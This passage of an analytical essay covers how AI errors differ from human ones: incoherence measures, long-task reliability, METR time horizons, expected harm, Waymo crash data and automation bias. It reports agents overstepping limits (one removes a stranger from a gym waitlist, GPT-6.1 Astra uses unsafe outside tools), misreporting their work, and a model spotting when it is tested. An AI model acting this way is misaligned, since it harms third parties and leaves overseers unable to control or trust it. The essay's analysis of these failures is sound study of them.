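The arithmetic is simplest for a coding test that a program either passes (1) or fails (0). If a model's programs pass with probability p, then

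error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of exactly p. A test that the model fails every time has an incoherence of 0, and one that it fails in a tenth of its attempts has 0.9. Across many tests, incoherence therefore measures the extent to which a model's failures occur on tasks it can usually do. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on probabilities and found the same overall pattern.

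Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Their clearest finding was that a model's errors became more incoherent the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions usually involve longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

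Larger Qwen3 models did better at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, although the trend there was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

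Averaging several answers reduces the inconsistent part of a model's error. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini and found that variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias did not change. This method suits a multiple-choice test better than an agent at work, because some actions, such as deleting a disk, can't be undone and tried again.

The study concludes that future AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One weakness in this conclusion is that incoherence is measured as a share of total error, so it can rise while the number of inconsistent errors falls. For example, if a model's total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10 while its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the inconsistent part shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. Larger models in the study generally made fewer errors.

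The measure also counts almost any rare disaster as incoherent. Suppose an agent does what its owner wants in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the other run it skilfully steals the owner's money. By the formula above, its incoherence is 0.999. But the agent could still have been competently pursuing a goal when it stole the money, whatever triggered the theft, so a high score shows only that a failure is unusual for the model, not that it is aimless.

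The choice of tasks also matters. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known right answers, and they believe that none of these meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They grant that if training did reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would eventually make up most of the error as models improved, because the other parts would shrink towards zero. Bostrom and Russell fear a similar outcome.

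The evidence on absurd errors is indirect, because models can be inconsistent in ways that people are too. A student might also waver between two plausible answers to a difficult chemistry question. The models studied also date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best of late 2026. The result about length is still worrying for agents, because they reason and act for much longer than a chatbot answering a single question.

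### Long tasks

Rare slips matter more in longer tasks, even if the chance of a slip at each step stays the same. If each step succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability rⁿ. An agent that is 99.9 percent reliable at each step will complete 1,000 steps without a slip only about 37 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
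|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Real tasks are easier than this in one respect, because agents can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets 99.9 percent of steps right and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises to about 90 percent. An agent can repair most programming errors, since it can run the program and see it fail, but it usually cannot reverse a payment to a stranger.

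Slips are probably not independent either. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get every later step wrong, while another run goes perfectly. When mistakes cluster like this, more runs finish without any mistakes than the formula predicts, and the runs that go wrong tend to go badly wrong.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how reliability changes with the length of a task. It records how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, mostly software work, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate how a model's chance of success varies with task length. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent. Its 80 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 percent.

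A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from the same month, had a shorter 50 percent horizon, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80 percent horizon, at 32 minutes. A company that needed a job done reliably might sensibly have preferred GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though it looked weaker on the better-known 50 percent measure.

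If failures came from slips at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

If Claude Opus 4.5 slipped at a steady rate, its figure would be about 93 minutes. Its actual figure of 27 minutes means that it failed more short tasks, relative to long ones, than a steady rate would produce. METR attributed this unusual pattern to the model's success on longer tasks. Some short tasks may also have needed a skill that the model lacked. The gap alone does not show that the model made absurd errors.

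These numbers are imprecise. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20, because METR had few tasks that long. It introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, and a correction that March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

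Performance at higher reliability has also improved quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, calculated that METR's 80 percent horizons were doubling about every four months. This is fair evidence for advocates of scale, but an 80 percent success rate is far too low for handling money or live databases. If errors occur at a constant rate, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Checking such a figure would require a very large number of tasks, almost all of them free of faults.

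### From misunderstanding to overstepping

More capable agents can also fail in ways that earlier agents could not. TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* retells a 2026 case first reported by the ABC in Australia. A man called Andrew used Claude, connected to OpenClaw, to book a gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it book further ahead than the gym normally allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist, and it did so by removing a customer ahead of him. When he asked it to put the customer back, the agent replied that it couldn't.

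A weaker agent would probably have told Andrew that it could not change the waitlist. This one understood how the list worked and what he wanted from it, whereas Lobstar Wilde misread its own balance. The waitlist error is also less clearly one that no human would make. Most human assistants would not delete a stranger's place to please a client, but some people do jump queues when they think nobody will notice.

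TechRadar argues that agents cheat because nobody has told them what counts as cheating. Its writer now ends every request by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to leave other people's bookings alone. On this account, the agent broke an unstated rule because it lacked common sense. On Bostrom and Russell's account, it may have known that removing someone was wrong and done it anyway, because its training gave more weight to completing the request. That would be a failure of motivation, in the sense that training made some outcomes influence the agent's actions more than others, whether or not the agent feels any desire.

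A simple experiment could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could start with Wu and colleagues' method of asking about the central fact alone, in this case whether an assistant may remove a stranger from a waitlist to help a client. If the same model answered yes, it would lack the relevant knowledge. If it answered no, researchers could repeat the original task with a neutral reminder that other customers were waiting for the same places. If the agent then left the list alone, its original error was probably a failure to apply that knowledge. If it still removed somebody, the error would be harder to excuse as a lack of common sense. TechRadar mentions no such test and reports only one user's account.

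OpenAI has tested for this kind of behaviour more systematically. On September 28, 2026, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation. It also fell short in telling users what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when this was unsafe.

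The model had improved at complex tasks and at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before the work is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A missing file and a locked door can both keep an agent from finishing a task. A good assistant looks for the file but asks before trying the lock, and telling these obstacles apart takes common sense about what barriers are for.

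Training can also reward overstepping. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for finishing a task, and ignoring a restriction raises its chance of finishing from 60 to 90 percent, an average gain of 0.3. If graders notice the violation 20 percent of the time and deduct 1, the average penalty is 0.2, so training will favour ignoring the restriction. If they notice it 40 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.4, so training will favour respecting it. If penalties are harsher still, the model may become lazy again, learning to give up whenever a restriction might apply.

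OpenAI's plans suggest that it regards the problem as at least partly one of training. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company kept the underlying model, would look for the root cause, and intended to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right behaviour. OpenAI would probably be less willing to build on the model if it lacked everyday knowledge. But this is weak evidence, since reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to use what it knows. False reports also don't prove an intention to deceive, since the agent that ordered 72 eggs gave a false explanation with no obvious reason to lie.

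Overstepping has not grown steadily from one model to the next. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users want. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a deliberate slowing of the company's releases. All these comparisons rest on OpenAI's own tests, but the company had little reason to invent a fault that led it to cancel a release.

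### Evidence that absurd errors are fading

Average scores can rise while absurd errors remain just as common, so convincing evidence that they are disappearing would have to come from easy tasks. The easy everyday tasks proposed for comparing people with machines would work, if researchers kept them private and ran each new generation of models on them many times. If absurd errors are disappearing, their number per thousand attempts should fall with each generation. A fall in their share of all errors would not be enough, because that share also depends on how many ordinary mistakes a model makes.

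The decline would also have to keep pace with the growing length of tasks. If people give agents tasks twice as long, the rate of unrepaired slips per step has to halve to keep the same chance of finishing without one. METR's 80 percent horizons suggest that something like this has been happening in software. Similar measurements at 99 or 99.9 percent, covering payments, bookings and files, would be far more informative about absurd errors. They should count side effects as well as whether the agent finished, since Andrew's agent did finish its task of moving him up the list.

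Researchers would need to record overstepping separately from misunderstanding. If misunderstandings became rare while agents kept removing strangers from waitlists, Pinker would be right about the errors he had in mind, but Bostrom and Russell's concern would remain. Asking a model about each mistake in a fresh conversation, as in the waitlist experiment, would help tell the two kinds of error apart.

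Good results in a laboratory may not carry over to ordinary use. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when tested will look safer than it is. Developers would therefore also have to count the errors their agents make for real customers and publish how many tasks those agents attempted. Without that number, a rise in reported incidents would be as hard to interpret as the rise in TruDi reports.

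## Whether fewer errors make up for stranger ones

Even a full count of an agent's mistakes isn't enough to decide whether to use it, because one mistake can do more harm than a thousand others. One way to decide is to add up the harm from all its errors and compare the total with the harm people would cause doing the same work. Critics of that approach give extra weight to rare disasters that nobody can explain, and some would reject a machine even if it did less harm overall than people.

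### Expected harm

The expected harm of a decision is the sum, over every kind of error, of the error's probability p times its cost c:

H = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

In this invented example, a machine makes about a quarter as many errors as a person, but a few of them are absurd and very expensive.

| Error | Probability | Cost | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person, ordinary error | 2% | 10 | 0.20 |
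| Machine, ordinary error | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Machine, absurd error | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.50 |

The machine's total is 0.55, nearly three times the person's. The two totals are equal when 0.05 + 5,000q = 0.20, where q is the probability of the absurd error, so q = 0.00003, or 0.003 percent.

Showing that a machine is this reliable takes a lot of testing. If the chance of an absurd error on each trial is q, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/q. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.003 percent, a tester needs about 100,000 trials without an absurd error. A shorter test can badly mislead. The machine in the table would get through 1,000 trials without an absurd error about 90 percent of the time, and would then look four times safer than the person. The trials also have to resemble real use, because 100,000 trials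 with polite customers would provide little evidence of how an agent copes with a customer who wants to rob it.

The example also favors the person by assuming they never make a catastrophic error. If people made the 5,000-point error as often as the machine does, their expected harm would be 0.70 and the machine would be the better choice. Insurers' records made it possible to estimate how often surgeons make the worst mistakes. A new machine has no such records, so the comparison often depends on two very small error rates, at least one of which nobody knows.

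### Reasons to weigh disasters more heavily

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state road-safety offices, favors judging driverless cars by the total harm they cause. In the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that introducing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

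A proper calculation already includes some of the extra weight that critics want. Losing $5,000 at once can be worse than losing $10 on 500 occasions, because the large loss may mean missing the rent. In that case, the calculation should count the large error as costing more than $5,000.

The calculation should also include uncertainty about the error rate. Suppose engineers understand the absurd error in the example and know that its rate is 0.001 percent. The machine's expected harm is then 0.10, half the person's. If instead nobody can explain the error, and its rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1 percent, the average rate is about 0.05 percent and the expected harm rises to roughly 2.6. Even someone who cares only about total harm therefore has good reason to fear inexplicable errors, because the higher rate is hard to rule out without an explanation.

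Another objection is that a machine that makes fewer errors may still harm people whom humans would not have harmed. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city, and driverless cars would kill 20, of whom 15 would have survived among human drivers. The driverless cars would save 95 people and kill 15 others. The 15 deaths would get more attention because their families could blame a particular piece of software, while nobody could name the 95 people saved. But that is a weak reason to prefer the city with 80 more deaths. The objection is stronger when a machine moves risk onto people who gain nothing from it, such as pedestrians who never ride in the cars.

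### Driverless cars

Waymo's taxis provide the best data for such a comparison. In the newest peer-reviewed study that the company lists, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. They found that the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which summarises the research, reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

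Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, using the same methods. Its cars were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. They were in 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than expected at that rate, but the reduction was much smaller for some types of crash than for others.

| Crashes with any injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
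|---|---:|---:|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hurt | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist hurt | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the expected injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. The figures do not show who hit whom. Waymo's software may be unable to prevent other drivers from running into its cars, or the cars may brake in ways drivers behind them do not expect. The drop in pedestrian injuries suggests that the cars are not shifting risk to people outside them.

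*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, covered about 50 million miles. Until federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers estimated which incidents a human driver would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that only 22 percent of the 736 incidents the researchers reviewed, from several companies, met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

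IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. This is good evidence that Waymo did not get its result by choosing a favourable method. But both studies rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, so they are not fully independent.

The human benchmark is also lenient in one respect, because it includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those of people who drive newer cars, who make fewer claims than average. Over 25 million miles, Waymo still had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

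These figures cannot yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had three or four in the distance Waymo has covered. About 15 percent of the time, they would have had one or none by chance. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are at least as safe as people. Waymo has driven almost that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo car and other vehicles. The company says it does not have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

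Crash figures leave out strange behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Even so, self-driving cars' lower injury rate is hard to cancel out, because absurd errors would have to seriously injure about 55 more people every 271 million miles. A single car can injure only a limited number of people, but a flaw that affects thousands of cars at once could injure that many.

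### One flaw in every car

Suppose that 4,000 people each have a 1 in 4,000 chance of making a certain dangerous mistake on a given day. On average, one of them will make it, and the chance that more than five do is about 1 in 1,700. Now suppose that 4,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1 in 4,000 chance per day of failing in all of them together. The average is still one failure a day, but nearly every day has none, and about once in 11 years all 4,000 cars fail. Ambulances and hospitals can cope with one crash a day but could not cope with 4,000 at once, so the same average number of crashes would cause more harm if they happened together.

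Real flaws usually fall between these cases, because every car has the flaw but only some encounter the situation that triggers it. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its cars because they could drive past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports 3,871 recalled cars and at least 13 incidents. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled cars because they could enter flooded roads.

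A single event can trigger the same error in cars across a whole city. When a power cut in December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. The software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sent a request for confirmation to staff at a remote centre, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were late. Human drivers also handle dark signals badly, but they make different mistakes from one another.

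Running the same software in every car also has advantages. Waymo took its whole fleet off the freeways while it worked on a repair, which would be impossible with a city's human drivers. A successful repair also reaches every car, while new human drivers each have to learn from the beginning. But an update can also introduce a flaw in every car, and because Waymo's figures combine many versions of its software, they are weaker evidence about a new one. The technology writer Om Malik makes a similar point about programming, where a model that has learned something wrong can repeat the error in every project it works on.

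### How people react to a silly mistake

People decide whether to rely on a machine partly based on the mistakes they have seen it make. Malik describes research suggesting that people expect machines to be perfect and judge their failures more harshly than human ones. The kind of failure also matters. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lowered their estimate of a model's accuracy more after it failed an easy task than after it failed a hard one.

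Among people, failing an easy task is strong evidence of incompetence. Suppose that nine in ten accountants are good, that a good one gets an easy sum wrong 1 percent of the time, and that a bad one gets it wrong 30 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, an accountant who gets it wrong has only a 23 percent chance of being good. Now suppose that nine in ten accounting programs are good, that good ones get the same sum wrong 5 percent of the time, and that bad ones get it wrong 10 percent of the time. A program that gets it wrong still has an 82 percent chance of being good. Someone who judges the program as they would an accountant will reject a tool that is probably good.

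In experiments described in *Human Learning about AI*, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people expected tasks that are hard for people to be hard for an AI system too. They therefore drew strong conclusions about its overall ability when it failed a task that is easy for people or succeeded at one that is hard for them. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed potential users answers from a parenting-advice chatbot. Some unhelpful answers were less like what a person might say than others, though no more informative about the chatbot's quality. Those answers reduced trust more, and people were less likely to use the chatbot afterwards. Presenting an AI system as humanlike could make this misjudgment worse.

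The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. If a system solves a hard problem, people may stop checking its answers to easy ones. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?* (2024). They showed participants a question that a person or a language model had got right or wrong, and asked them to predict whether the same person or model would answer a related question correctly. Across about 19,000 predictions on 79 kinds of task, participants did fairly well with people but much worse with language models.

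Vafa and colleagues then used the judgments to work out which questions people would give to each model. When the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on those questions. GPT-4 was more accurate overall, but people who saw it succeed could come to rely on it where it failed. The models are old, and newer ones may fail in fewer places, but users can't tell where those places are from a better average alone.

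Distrusting an AI system after a silly mistake is therefore sometimes an overreaction and sometimes sensible. One absurd error may be poor evidence about the system's average performance, but it is better evidence that the system makes absurd errors, which matters more to someone about to give it access to a bank account.

### Gains from making different errors

A machine that fails on different cases from people can be a useful partner. As with majority voting, a second opinion helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. When the person and the machine disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe.

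Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They took 2,133 written medical cases for which doctors had made 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, and had five language models make lists for the same cases. They merged lists with a rule that gives more weight to diagnoses near the top. In a simple version, a diagnosis gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. If a doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot second, and a model lists the blood clot first and heart failure second, the blood clot comes first with 1.5 points, ahead of pneumonia with 1.

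The five models together did better than 85 percent of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to the different errors that people and models make, since doctors often knew the right diagnosis when the models missed it. The result held across medical specialties and levels of experience. However, the study used written cases rather than patients, and the doctors answered without seeing the models' answers, so the models' errors could not influence them.

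A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings.

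### When the person misses the machine's error

The gain can disappear if people see the machine's answer before forming their own. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
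|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

People can also reject a machine's good advice. In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult cases, and doctors who could not scored 74 percent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 such experiments in the same year and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when to overrule it.

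Absurd errors should be the easiest for people to catch. In Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study of faces, volunteers rejected nearly all of the software's false matches. The software alone was right on 93.5 percent of all pairs, and in a simulation, having people review a tenth of the pairs raised that to about 96 percent. But the volunteers judged the faces without seeing the software's answers, and they had more trouble with errors that both of the networks tested had made than with errors that only one had made.

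In the invented example, a reviewer would have to catch 70 percent of the machine's absurd errors, cutting their rate from 0.01 to 0.003 percent, for the expected harm to match that of the person working alone. The very experienced radiologists were right 45 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A reviewer who did as well would leave an expected harm of about 0.33, still worse than the person alone. But the radiologists met wrong suggestions often, while this reviewer would see one absurd error in 10,000 cases and might well have stopped looking by then.
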